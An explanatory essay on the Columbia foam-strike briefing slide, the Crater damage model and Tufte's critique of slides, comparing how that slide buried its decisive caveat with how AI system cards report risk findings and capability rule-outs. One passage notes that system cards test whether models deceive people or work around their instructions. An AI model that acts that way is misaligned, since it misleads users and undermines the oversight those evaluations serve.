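# The Columbia foam-strike slides and AI system cards: how risk reports lose their caveats

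## What was the Columbia debris briefing, and what is an AI system card?

The Columbia debris briefing was a presentation that a team of engineers gave at NASA on 24 January 2003, while the space shuttle *Columbia* was in orbit with seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch eight days earlier, and the team had since been estimating the damage. The engineers reported that their limited analysis showed no danger to the flight. But the foam had broken open the front edge of the wing, and on 1 February *Columbia* came apart over Texas on its way home, killing the crew.

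An AI system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new AI model. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and which risks the developer thinks remain.

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, argued that the layout of one slide from the briefing hid its most important fact. The engineers had written that fact on the bottom line, but it made no visible difference to what NASA did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprinted the slide with Tufte's criticisms. System cards also contain findings that hold only under certain conditions, and a reader may well miss the conditions.

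### The flight and the foam

*Columbia* lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 10:39 a.m. on 16 January 2003 for a 16-day science mission, the 113th flight of the shuttle programme. At launch a shuttle consisted of the winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external fuel tank insulated with foam, and two solid-fuel boosters. At 81.7 seconds into the flight, a large piece of foam came off near the point where struts joined the tank to the orbiter, and about two-tenths of a second later it hit the left wing. NASA's film analysts estimated that the piece measured 21 to 27 inches by 12 to 18 inches.

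Foam is light, and much of the later argument was about whether it could do real harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the force of the impact to the difference in speed. Once loose, the foam slowed very quickly in the air while the shuttle did not, so the orbiter in effect ran into it at about 545 miles per hour.

Nobody saw the foam hit the wing during the launch. A NASA photo group checks the film of every launch, and it found nothing when it first looked at the video that day. Higher-resolution film showed the strike the next morning, but none of the dozen camera sites had a clear view of the impact. One camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third had caught only the upper side of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the climb. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked that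 day whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. The Board counted this as the first of three such requests during the flight, none of which produced a picture.

### Who told whom

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance made up the Debris Assessment Team. United Space Alliance, owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, was NASA's main contractor for flying the shuttle. Boeing's engineers did the specialised damage calculations. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance co-chaired the team.

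United Space Alliance engineers had classed the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside past experience. For such cases, NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a place under the programme's managers, but nobody set one up. The Debris Assessment Team had the right people for the job, in the Board's view, but managers gave it no guidance except the date on which they expected its results.

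Like any engineering analysis, those results went first to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support office for a flight in progress, where NASA and contractor staff sat at consoles and logged problems. Its manager, Don McCormack, then passed them to the Mission Management Team, the senior managers who ran the flight and decided what to do about problems. Linda Ham chaired the team. NASA's rules required it to meet every day of a mission, but it met only five times during *Columbia*'s flight.

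Ham also decided to drop the request for pictures. NASA made an official request to the Department of Defense on 22 January and withdrew it within 90 minutes, according to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case drawn from the inquiry's findings. Ham had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none of them claimed one, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. Its members then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, which meant showing that the damage was serious, but they needed the pictures to find out whether it was.

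So they had to calculate the damage. Over the weekend after launch, a Boeing engineer had run Crater, a Boeing formula that uses the size, density and speed of a piece of debris to predict how deep it will cut into a heat-shield tile. Engineers had checked Crater against test shots with pieces of up to three cubic inches. Those tests set its validated range, the conditions under which somebody has compared a model's predictions with real results. The foam that hit *Columbia* was hundreds of times larger, a fact that appears on the bottom line of the slide. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted the prediction, partly because Crater had overstated the damage in the small tests and partly because the formula ignores the denser, stronger layer at the base of each tile.

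The briefing to the Mission Evaluation Room began at 7 a.m. on 24 January. Engineers filled the room and lined the hallway outside, which suggests how worried NASA's technical staff were. Boeing and United Space Alliance staff presented five damage scenarios and had not finished a sixth. They stressed that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece of foam far bigger than anything in its test data. Engineers who attended told the Board that managers seemed to focus on the answer rather than the doubts that might undermine it.

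An hour later McCormack summarised this aloud to the Mission Management Team. He brought no charts, so he did not show the slide that later became famous to the managers who had the power to act. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this" about the size of the debris and where it had hit. But he also said that the analysis showed no burn-through and no safety-of-flight issue, NASA's phrase for a problem that could endanger the shuttle. Ham asked whether that left only some tiles to replace after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

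The night before the briefing, flight controllers e-mailed *Columbia*'s commander and pilot about the foam, mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. The controllers assured them there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Tile and reinforced carbon-carbon

The briefing dealt mostly with the shuttle's tiles, but the part that failed was made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard material of layered graphite cloth. Silica tiles that were about 90 percent air covered most of the orbiter's hotter surfaces, including its underside. They insulated very well and could withstand 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, but the air at the nose and the front edges of the wings reached 2,800 to 3,000 degrees during re-entry. The builders used RCC in those places, with 22 curved panels along the front of each wing.

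A gouge in a tile leaves some insulation in place, so the metal underneath gets hotter than it should but may not fail. A hole in an RCC panel lets hot air straight into the hollow space behind it, where it can reach the wing's aluminium frame. The original design requirements were based on the assumption that debris would never threaten the front edge of the wing during launch. The edge only had to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-cent coin dropped from a foot.

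Some of the people closest to the problem believed the opposite. On 17 January a manager at United Space Alliance wrote to colleagues that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage". He had some grounds for thinking so, since RCC panels had been hit many times over twenty years of flights and nothing had gone through one, but the objects that hit them were small.

The Debris Assessment Team also looked at RCC, but more briefly. Its analysts used a formula, similar to Crater, that engineers had checked in 1984 by firing small cylinders of ice at RCC. The formula predicted penetration at any impact angle above 15 degrees. A separate study of the foam's likely path produced fifteen scenarios, and in the only one where the foam hit RCC, the angle was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were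 uneasy about this judgment, but the team did no further work on RCC, and neither the Mission Evaluation Room nor the Mission Management Team ever got a full account of the assumptions behind the judgment.

*Columbia* reached the upper atmosphere at 8:44 a.m. on 1 February with a breach in the left wing near the eighth RCC panel. Hot air entered the breach, widened it and melted the aluminium behind. Four and a half minutes into re-entry, a sensor in the wing registered unusual strain, but the reading went only to an onboard recorder. In Mission Control everything looked normal until 8:54, when four temperature sensors in the wing stopped giving readings. The commander's last words came at 8:59:32 and were cut off partway. Within a minute, people on the ground in Texas were filming the break-up, about 16 minutes before *Columbia* was due to land.

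This complicates the usual lesson of the slide. The slide was about tile, but the part that failed was the RCC. A reader who understood the bottom line would have learned that the tile calculation was unreliable, which was a good reason to get pictures of the wing. They would not have learned that the RCC had a hole in it, because nobody at NASA knew that at the time.

### What a system card is

The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in a paper released in October 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to publish a page or two with every trained model, stating what it was built for, what data it was tested on, and how well it did for different groups of people and in different conditions. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.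 Such a program can have high overall accuracy but do badly on older faces, for example, and the card would show this. The template's last heading was "Caveats and Recommendations". The model card was already an attempt to ensure that people who repeated a claim about a model also repeated the conditions attached to it.

The name "system card" came into use in 2022, when Meta and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both adopted it. "System" replaced "model" because the public rarely uses a model on its own. The developer adds instructions, filters that block some requests, and monitoring for misuse, and a test of the model alone can miss their effects. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 did much to set the pattern for large language models, which produce text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes system cards, while Google still calls its similar documents model cards.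 A card for a leading model is now far longer than two pages. It typically includes scores on standard tests, results of attempts to get the model to help with crimes, tests of dangerous skills in fields such as biology and hacking, and observations of whether the model deceives people or works around its instructions.

The developer writes the system card for its own model. It also writes the launch post, usually a web page or presentation, which announces the model's release and often comes out on the same day as the card. The launch post is meant to win users, so it leads with what the model does well, often in a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. A reader would expect the card to explain how the developer got those scores and what the tests could not determine.

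In these documents, a *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, such as enough skill in biology to give an untrained person real help towards making a weapon. A *rule-out* is a developer's judgement that a model has not reached such a threshold. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its task and tools during a test and collects its answers. The same model can score differently with a different harness.

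Of the three, the rule-out is closest to "no safety-of-flight issue". Both state that a danger is absent, and both are only as good as the tests and assumptions behind them, which outsiders often have trouble checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about leading AI systems rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its conclusions carry over to other settings. They add that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. They use these points to argue for independent auditors with access to companies' private records. Their claim is about public information in general, so it does not establish that any particular card misleads anyone.

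Two failures in the Columbia case are easy to confuse. The engineers reached a mistaken conclusion, which better slides could not have corrected. Separately, managers gave the engineers' doubts about that conclusion less weight at each step up, although the engineers had stated them and McCormack had repeated some of them. The comparison with system cards concerns this second failure. The *headline claim* is the finding given in a title, summary or launch post. The *decisive caveat* is a condition that, if it fails, reverses or voids that claim. If a document contains both, and both are true, can it still leave its reader with the wrong belief about a risk?

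## What did the Boeing slide say, and what did it make hard to see?

In the slide's title, the engineers wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", which is good news to an engineer. On the last line, they gave the volume of the foam that hit *Columbia* as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the foam in the tests as 3. Both statements were accurate as far as anyone knew that week, but the last line undermines the title. To see why, a reader had to know something about Crater, the Boeing formula behind the slide.

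### How Crater worked

Engineers devised the original equation in 1966, during the Apollo programme, to estimate the damage from micrometeoroids, the specks of rock that hit spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to check whether ice falling off the fuel tank could hurt the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board prints it like this:

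$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

- $p$ is the depth of the hole.
- $L$ and $d$ are the length and diameter of the piece of foam, and $\rho_P$ is its density.
- $V$ is the part of the foam's speed that goes straight into the tile. (The Board's key has "at right angle to foam", presumably a slip for "tile".)
- $V^*$ is the speed the foam needs to break through the tile's hard coating.
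- $S_T$ is the tile's compressive strength and $\rho_T$ its density.
- 0.0195 is an empirical constant, which means that it comes from test results and not from theory.

Size affects the predicted depth directly because $d$ also appears outside the ratio $L/d$. If a piece of foam becomes three times as long and three times as thick, $L/d$ stays the same and the predicted hole becomes three times as deep.

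Speed is harder to deal with because the foam doesn't get through the coating below $V^*$, and just above it the predicted depth climbs fast. Boeing's analysts estimated over the first weekend that the foam hit at about 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. At such a shallow angle, most of the speed carries the foam along the tile. At 20 degrees, only about 257 feet per second drives it in. The slide gives 200 feet per second as the speed at which a three-cubic-inch piece breaks through. With those numbers, foam hitting at 15 degrees makes no hole, and the predicted depth doubles between 17 and 20 degrees. This is only a rough illustration, since a bigger piece should break through at a lower speed and none of Crater's tests had measured how much lower. But it helps explain why the team cared so much about exactly where and how the foam had hit.

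Engineers had compared Crater's predictions with ice tests in 1978 and foam tests in 1979 and 1999. No test piece was bigger than three cubic inches, and each hit a single tile, whereas the shuttle's tiles are mounted in groups. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. That belief was hard to justify by 1999, because a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank in 1983, and a 26-by-10-inch piece in 1992.

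The Board sets the limits of those tests beside the values for *Columbia*:

| Quantity | Checked range | *Columbia*'s foam | Inside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 | yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | yes |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | yes |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | no |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | no |
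| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and the denser LI-2200 | partly |

Someone who checked only the inputs to the equation would have found three of them in range and one, the diameter, three times too big, which might not have seemed serious. The length-to-diameter ratio doesn't help, because a small object and a large one can have the same ratio.

The slide's foam volume of 1,920 cubic inches comes from one of the weekend estimates of the foam's size, 20 inches by 16 by 6, and is 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch test piece. The Board's best estimate was 400 times, which corresponds to a block of 20 inches by 10 by 6, or 1,200 cubic inches. (Its report is inconsistent about who estimated 1,200 cubic inches. The main text presents 400 times as the Board's own figure, but a box on Crater attributes the 1,200 to the initial analysis during the flight.) Volume is the right comparison for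 the energy of the blow, since at the same density and speed a piece with 400 times the volume carries 400 times the energy.

Crater has no input for volume, though, so the analysts had to represent the block of foam as a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across. The cylinder's volume was about 565 cubic inches, less than half the block's.

The Board wrote that outside its validated limits, Crater's "precision is unknown". The Boeing engineer who ran it that weekend had formal training on the program but had used it only twice, and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. At the time, Boeing was finishing moving this work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston. *Columbia*'s flight was the first in which the experienced Huntington Beach analysts were not directly involved, and the engineer did not consult them.

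### Why the team set the prediction aside

The Debris Assessment Team had two reasons for not believing that the foam had made a hole deeper than the tile, and one was much better than the other.

The weaker reason was that Crater had overstated the damage in the small tests. The team used the formula's behaviour inside its validated range to correct a prediction far outside it, where nobody knew whether the formula would predict too much or too little damage.

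When a formula exaggerates the depth of a hole and still predicts a shallow one, the shuttle is probably fine and the engineers can stop. If it predicts a deep hole, they have learned little and need a better test. *Columbia*'s analysts got a prediction of a deep hole, but they expected a shallow one because the formula exaggerates.

The better reason was the stronger, "densified" layer at the base of each tile. Crater has only one value for a tile's strength and one for its density, so it can't represent this layer. The Board describes the engineers as judging, not calculating, how much the layer would help. Strength has a weak effect in Crater because it enters as a fourth root, so a tile would need to be sixteen times as strong to halve the predicted depth. A real densified layer may stop foam better than that suggests, but finding out would have required firing foam at one.

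Much of the later analysis depended on this judgement. Two days after the briefing, the team finished its sixth damage scenario, which covered the area around the landing gear door. The engineers assumed a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long that reached down to the densified layer, and they calculated how hot the structure behind it would get. They found some damage to the door but no burn-through. The heating calculation may have been sound, but it relied on the gouge stopping where the team had judged it would.

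The team did have some evidence from real flights. After the 1992 flight that lost the 26-by-10-inch piece, inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, but it was only half an inch deep. Boeing's engineers used heating data from that flight in their work. This one case was arguably better evidence than tests with tiny pieces, but the depth of a gouge depends so heavily on the speed and angle of the strike that the next one could have been very different.

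Programs such as Dyna, which simulate an impact in detail, could handle a wider range of sizes and materials than Crater. Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because checking their results against tests would have taken too long. So the team had Crater, a fast formula that didn't fit the case. The engineers also knew that their answer depended on where the foam had landed, since the seals around the landing gear doors, for example, were more vulnerable than most of the underside.

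### The estimate for the front of the wing

The analysis was even more limited for the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) on the wing's front edge, the part that failed. The RCC formula was based on 1984 tests that used ice cylinders only 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It was originally meant to help designers choose how thick the panels should be, not to assess damage during a flight.

That formula predicted a hole at any angle above 15 degrees, and the one path that took the foam to the RCC had an impact angle of 21 degrees. The analysts still concluded "no penetration", using what the Board calls a "qualitative extrapolation" of the test data together with engineering judgement. They reasoned that foam, being less dense, would be harmless at angles up to 21 degrees, the same angle as the predicted impact.

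They were right about the density, but they left out the size of the piece. Ice weighs about 57 pounds per cubic foot, so one of the 1984 cylinders weighed a little over an ounce. A 1,200-cubic-inch block of foam at 2.4 pounds per cubic foot weighs about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much. Density matters because a soft, light object spreads its blow and breaks up, but nobody could have known from those tests how far that would make up for the weight. Nobody tested the panels against a strike like this one until after the accident.

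### The slide, line by line

The famous slide deals only with tile and includes none of the RCC reasoning. The table below puts its eleven lines, including the title, in plainer language and keeps some of the original wording. SOFI, which appears throughout the original, stands for spray-on foam insulation. The numbers on the left are levels of importance, judged from the indentation, with the title as 1.

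| Level | Line |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Test data indicate "conservatism" about foam getting into tile |
| 2 | The engineers went back over the foam tests behind Crater, along with Southwest Research data |
| 3 | Crater "overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" |
| 4 | Whether foam first gets in depends on its speed straight into the tile |
| 5 | That speed varies with the size of the piece, for example 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches |
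| 4 | Soft foam needs "significant energy" to get through the hard coating |
| 5 | Test results show "that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" |
| 4 | Once through the coating, foam "can cause significant damage" |
| 5 | Beyond that point, small changes in energy can cause "significant tile damage" |
| 3 | The flight condition is "significantly outside of test database" |
| 4 | The foam on *Columbia* was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests |

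The Board, following Edward Tufte, counts six levels for these eleven simple sentences, though the lines seem to occupy five. Either is a lot for so little text, and the levels don't match what mattered. Two of the three lines at the lowest level are among the most alarming on the slide: foam can get through, and once it does, a little more energy can do a lot more harm. They appear beneath lines about how hard it is for foam to get in.

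The engineers gave the warning about the test range a dash, the same rank as the line about Crater's overprediction, although people often describe it as being at the lowest level. They put it last, however, with the two numbers one level further down. A reader going from top to bottom would have read about eight lines on how foam behaves in tests before learning that the tests weren't like the flight.

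Tufte's first complaint was about the slide's title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could reasonably think this meant that the damage estimate for *Columbia* was on the safe side, but it meant that the models had been conservative in old tests with small pieces. Tufte proposed "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. That goes a bit far, because a model can still happen to be right outside its validated range. A title like "Foam was 640 times larger than anything tested" would have been harder to dispute.

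The slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, and Tufte pointed out that the meaning changes almost every time. For Crater's overprediction, it means a difference someone could detect in a test of doubtful relevance. For the damage after penetration, it could mean enough to kill the crew. For the test database, it means a factor of 640. None of the five uses has the statistical meaning. A reader who sees the word so often is likely to stop noticing it, even in the warning, where it appears for the fifth time.

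The "it" in the line about mass and velocity is also ambiguous. Tufte and the Board both take it to mean damage to the tiles, but going by the line above, it more naturally means getting through the tile's coating. Readers shouldn't have to work this out, because this is where the engineers admit that something dangerous can happen, without naming it.

Tufte also objected that the slide writes cubic inches three different ways. This probably misled nobody. The Board mentions it as a sign of carelessness in a field where a wrong unit can cause mistakes, which seems about right.

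The slide doesn't give Crater's prediction of how deep the foam would go, or the thickness of a tile to compare it with. The team presented Crater's results for each scenario elsewhere in the briefing, but this slide gives a reason to discount the prediction without including the prediction itself. It also doesn't connect Crater's overprediction to the warning by stating that the engineers did not know how deep this piece of foam had gone.

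In a later passage, the Board concludes that the slide's headings, arrangement and bullet sizes "served to highlight what management already believed" (quoted on Tufte's website in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, 2003). This is a more careful claim than saying the slide caused the belief.

### Copies, errors and a puzzling date

The best-known version of the slide, in the Board's report, isn't an exact copy. Someone retyped it along with Tufte's notes. Martin Mangold, a reader on Tufte's site, compared the two versions and found that the copyist had misspelled a word in the notes and left an arrow pointing at a sentence it no longer concerned. The copyist had also made the diamond-shaped bullets round, which blurs the ranking that the Board was criticising. Tufte agreed and called the reworking "disturbing".

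At least one more difference is that the engineers reviewed "STS-107 Southwest Research data" in the Board's version, but "STS-87" data in *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, a plain transcript on a University of Edinburgh website. STS-107 was *Columbia*'s last flight, which was still in progress at the time, and STS-87 was an earlier flight that had come home with damaged tiles. "STS-87" is almost certainly right, as it is hard to see what tests of the STS-107 strike the engineers could have had by then.

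One of the notes contains a more important mistake. As the Board printed it, the note describes tile damage as the cause of *Columbia*'s destruction, but the Board found that the hole was in the RCC. Tufte had worked quickly. He explains in *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* (2003) that he first published his analysis of the slide online so that it could be part of the public discussion and the Board's work. The mistake doesn't affect his criticisms of the wording or layout, but it makes the slide look closer to the cause of the accident than it was.

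The slide's date is also unclear. The Board's version has "2/21/03" and the number 6 at its foot, but *Columbia* was lost almost three weeks before 21 February 2003, so this can't be the date of the briefing. Presentation programs can fill in the current date whenever someone opens or prints a file, which is probably what happened here, though that is a guess. Tufte's notes refer to three reports that engineers had prepared for NASA officials. The Board ties the slide to the Debris Assessment Team's briefing of 24 January and says that the team relied on slides from Boeing, but it doesn't identify the slide deck. These sources therefore don't establish which of the three reports the slide came from or when it was written.

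### Four faults to look for

Much of what went wrong on this slide and in the analysis behind it could happen in any technical report, with or without slides. Four faults seem worth checking for in other documents.

NASA's managers needed to know how badly the foam might have damaged the wing. The slide's title was about how Crater had performed against old tests, but it sounded like an answer to their question. A reader can catch this mismatch by writing down the decision at hand before reading the title, then checking whether the title, taken literally, bears on it.

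Another problem is a decisive caveat placed late or ranked low. If the last two lines of the slide are true, the line about overprediction doesn't support any conclusion about *Columbia*, so those two lines belonged next to it or above it. One way to find such caveats is to take each condition near the end of a document and ask how much of the title would still hold if that condition failed.

Vague words for large quantities are the easiest fault to spot and, when the author has the number, the easiest to repair. The engineers wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside" the tests and gave the two volumes on the next line, but left the reader to work out the ratio. Someone skimming the slide would have seen "significantly" for the fifth time and might well have moved on.

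The most serious fault is that the team explained away adverse results without testing the explanations. Crater predicted a deep hole, and the team concluded that Crater exaggerates and that the tile had held. The team would presumably have reached the same conclusion about the tile if Crater had predicted a shallow hole. Likewise, the formula for the RCC predicted penetration, and the analysts decided that foam was different. Either explanation could have been correct. But when every possible result of a calculation leads to the same conclusion, the calculation isn't evidence for it, and the conclusion rests on what the team already believed. This fault is also the hardest to see from outside. Better wording and layout would have fixed much of this slide, but a reader still would not have learned from it that Crater had predicted a hole right through the tile.

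## Is the slide format to blame, or any summary?

Edward Tufte used the Boeing slide to argue more broadly that slide software, especially PowerPoint, damages the thinking of people who use it for serious work. If he was right, engineers could avoid most of the danger by writing a proper report. But busy managers seldom read a long report in full, so somebody condenses it for them. If caveats disappear whenever people condense things, replacing slides with prose only postpones the loss.

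### Tufte's case against slides

Tufte complained in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* that slides hold too little information. A projected slide needs large type, and he estimated that the usual design leaves only 30 to 40 percent of the surface for new content, because frames, bullets and logos fill the rest. He collected 1,460 text slides from the internet and found a median of 40 words per slide, which takes about eight seconds to read silently. A presenter with more to say must spread it over many slides, so the audience struggles to compare figures it never sees side by side.

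Tufte's best demonstration uses a table from *The Lancet* of survival rates for 24 kinds of cancer. The table has 196 numbers, and next to each rate is its standard error, a measure of how far off the rate might be by chance. When Tufte put the same numbers into PowerPoint's default graphs, they took up six slides and nearly three times the area, and the rates became hard to compare. The data are the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the presentation. But Tufte chose the default graphs, and a careful presenter would probably have shown the table.

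He also objected to bullet lists, relying on Gordon Shaw, Robert Brown and Philip Bromiley, who argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998 that a list can show only that one item comes before another, that it matters more, or that both belong to the same set. Their example was a business plan that called for 25 percent more market share, 30 percent more profit and ten new products a year. The list didn't show which of these goals would bring about the others.

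This part of the argument fits Columbia well. The last line of the Boeing slide undermines the title, but a bullet list can't show that one item undermines another. In prose, the engineers would have needed a "but" or an "unless". A writer can omit those words too, but a reader is more likely to notice the gap in a paragraph than between two bullets.

Nested bullets add their own problem, because they rank points within a slide but not across a briefing. Every text slide in Boeing's three reports had four to six levels of bullets, and the ranking restarted on each slide, so nothing showed which point mattered most overall. Numbers and reasoning were also far apart, and 12 of the 14 slides with figures had no analysis next to them.

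Some of Tufte's own figures weaken his case against the slide format. The Boeing slides had a median of 97 words, more than twice as many as the slides he found online, so a lack of room is a poor explanation for what went wrong on them. He also reports that NASA engineers sent several hundred e-mails about the foam while *Columbia* was in orbit, 90 percent of them in ordinary sentences and paragraphs. This does show, as he says, that engineers can reason without bullets, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the e-mails didn't help. Engineers at NASA's Johnson and Langley centres wrote down their concerns, their questions and the action they wanted, but their messages circulated among colleagues and never reached the Mission Management Team.

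IBM and the military projected bullet lists with overhead projectors before PowerPoint existed. The physicist Richard Feynman complained about NASA's bullets after serving on the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a year before PowerPoint went on sale. Tufte's criticisms make more sense when applied to a style of briefing that PowerPoint made easier to produce than to the program itself.

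### What two reviews of NASA found

In *Response to PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), a discussion on his website, Tufte wrote that two review boards supported his view. He said they had examined hundreds of NASA slide decks and had both concluded that PowerPoint was the wrong tool for engineering reports and that technical reports were better.

For the Columbia board, this is roughly right. Its members were repeatedly surprised to receive slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports. The Board called the "endemic" use of slides in place of technical papers "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication at NASA". That wording makes slides an example of the problem, not necessarily its cause. The Board made the same complaint about squeezing an analysis into any standard form, and it blamed much of the loss of information on the number of people who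 pass it upward.

The other board, the Return to Flight Task Group, checked whether NASA had done what the Columbia board required before shuttles flew again. The criticism of PowerPoint comes from an annex to its final report called "Individual Member Observations", which the contents list separates from the group's own assessments (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005). Seven of the 26 members wrote the critical observations, according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). Those seven stated in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that their text was "not a set of conclusions" (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005).

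Tufte's summary turned the observations of seven people into the conclusion of a board. His essay did give the number, since a reader who proofread it in the same discussion quoted a sentence from it about "7 of Task Group Members". Tufte dropped the number when he condensed the point for the website, even though he wrote the summary in good prose without bullets.

The observations are still useful because the seven had watched NASA at work for about two years. Crippen and colleagues found that decisions and the reasons for them often existed only in slides or e-mails. Engineers sometimes defined a requirement in a presentation, got it approved with a cover letter and never moved it into a formal document. When the group asked for data, NASA often sent slides with no supporting documentation. Many young engineers did not seem to know how to write a technical report. The seven accepted slides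 as talking points but did not want them to replace or even supplement formal documents. Ruling out slides as supplements seems too strict, since a slide that points to a report is about the most useful kind.

They criticized documents that weren't slides just as harshly. Several times in early 2005, shuttle managers revised a narrative called *The Integrated Risk Acceptance Approach for Return to Flight*. It listed the known risks and noted which ones NASA had accepted, but it gave no reasons and had no named authors or signatures. Some officials also described the redesigned fuel tank as "safer", the "safest ever" or even "fixed". The tank may well have been safer, but nobody had established how dangerous the old one was or how much the new design had improved it.

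NASA reached a similar view in its own lessons-learned records. *Need for Increased Use of Formal Engineering Reports* (2004) notes that much of the data from independent assessments by NASA's safety engineers existed only as slides. It recommends reports, but adds that content should always come before format. *The Pitfalls of "Engineering-by-Presentation"* (2005) expresses concern about e-mail as well as slides, because both had replaced formal documentation. E-mail is mostly prose, so the problem common to both was the loss of a record that somebody had to number, check and sign.

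A narrower, better-supported criticism of slides is that when they replace a report, a manager who doubts a slide's title has nothing else to read. Boeing's engineers had two or three days to prepare their slides, so they probably couldn't have written a full report, but they could have written a two-page memo.

### Is it the tool or the author?

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, replied to Tufte in *In Defense of PowerPoint* (2004). He distinguished the speaker's notes, the slides shown to the audience and the handout people take away. Dense detail suits the handout, which people can read at their own pace, but an audience can't study a dense slide and listen at the same time. Jean-luc Doumont, an engineer who teaches scientific communication, argued in *Slides Are Not All Evil* (2005) that Tufte judged slides as if they were documents for reading, when they are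 meant to help a speaker get a message across.

Norman and Doumont are right about talks. But Boeing's slides also circulated as e-mail attachments, so people read them without a speaker, and the same file had to serve as both talk and record. By Norman's and Doumont's standards, the slide that hid the 640-fold difference in volume between the foam and the test pieces on its last line worked poorly both in a talk and as a record.

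Others have argued that the slide's writers chose the bullets and the title, and the software only made those choices easy. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) reports that the firm Communication Partners reworked the slide in PowerPoint. Its version sets out three experiments, each with a source, a result and a conclusion, and both the title and the last line make clear that the tests were insufficient to support any claim about the shuttle's safety. PowerPoint evidently allows an honest slide, but the exercise is weaker evidence of what tired engineers will produce with the default settings, since the revisers knew how the flight had ended and weren't working to a deadline set by a shuttle in orbit.

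William Drenttel, in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003), thought PowerPoint was "probably not a major contributor" to the accident, because people at NASA and Boeing had worried about the foam and the agency's culture had led managers to ignore them. He quotes Tufte as saying in an interview, "It's not that PowerPoint brought the Columbia down". Tufte complained there that the slides broke the argument into fragments. They disagree about how much this mattered, but neither thinks a better slide would certainly have saved the crew.

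Tufte had been in a similar dispute over *Challenger*. The night before the shuttle's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its boosters, argued that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. Managers overruled them. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte blamed the engineers' charts and drew the one he thought they should have shown, which plotted seal damage against temperature.

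Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They argued that he had misunderstood the engineers' case and had expected them to plot data they did not have that night. They also pointed out that his chart put seal temperatures from earlier flights on the same axis as the forecast air temperature for *Challenger*, which are different things. Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had tried to stop the launch, was defending his own conduct, but anyone can check the point about the axis. After an accident, everyone knows which variable mattered, so a chart of that variable looks like something the engineers should have thought of. The same applies to any improved version of the Columbia slide, including the title about foam 640 times larger than anything tested.

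### What experiments on slides can show

Most experiments on slides were done in classrooms. *Does Teaching with PowerPoint Increase Students' Learning?* (Baker, Goodboy, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) combined 48 studies that compared lessons with and without PowerPoint. On average, students learned the same amount either way. This is evidence against the strong claim that PowerPoint makes people stupid, but the studies usually compared it with a teacher using a blackboard, not with a technical report.

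How a slide is designed seems to matter more than whether one is used. In *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension* (2013), Joanna Garner and Michael Alley gave 110 engineering students a presentation on magnetic resonance imaging. Some saw slides with a short topic phrase as the title and bullets below, and others saw slides with a full-sentence title and a picture as evidence for it. The second group understood the material better and had fewer misconceptions. This supports Tufte's dislike of fragments and Doumont's view that an author can fix the problem without giving up slide software, but a full-sentence title can still mislead.

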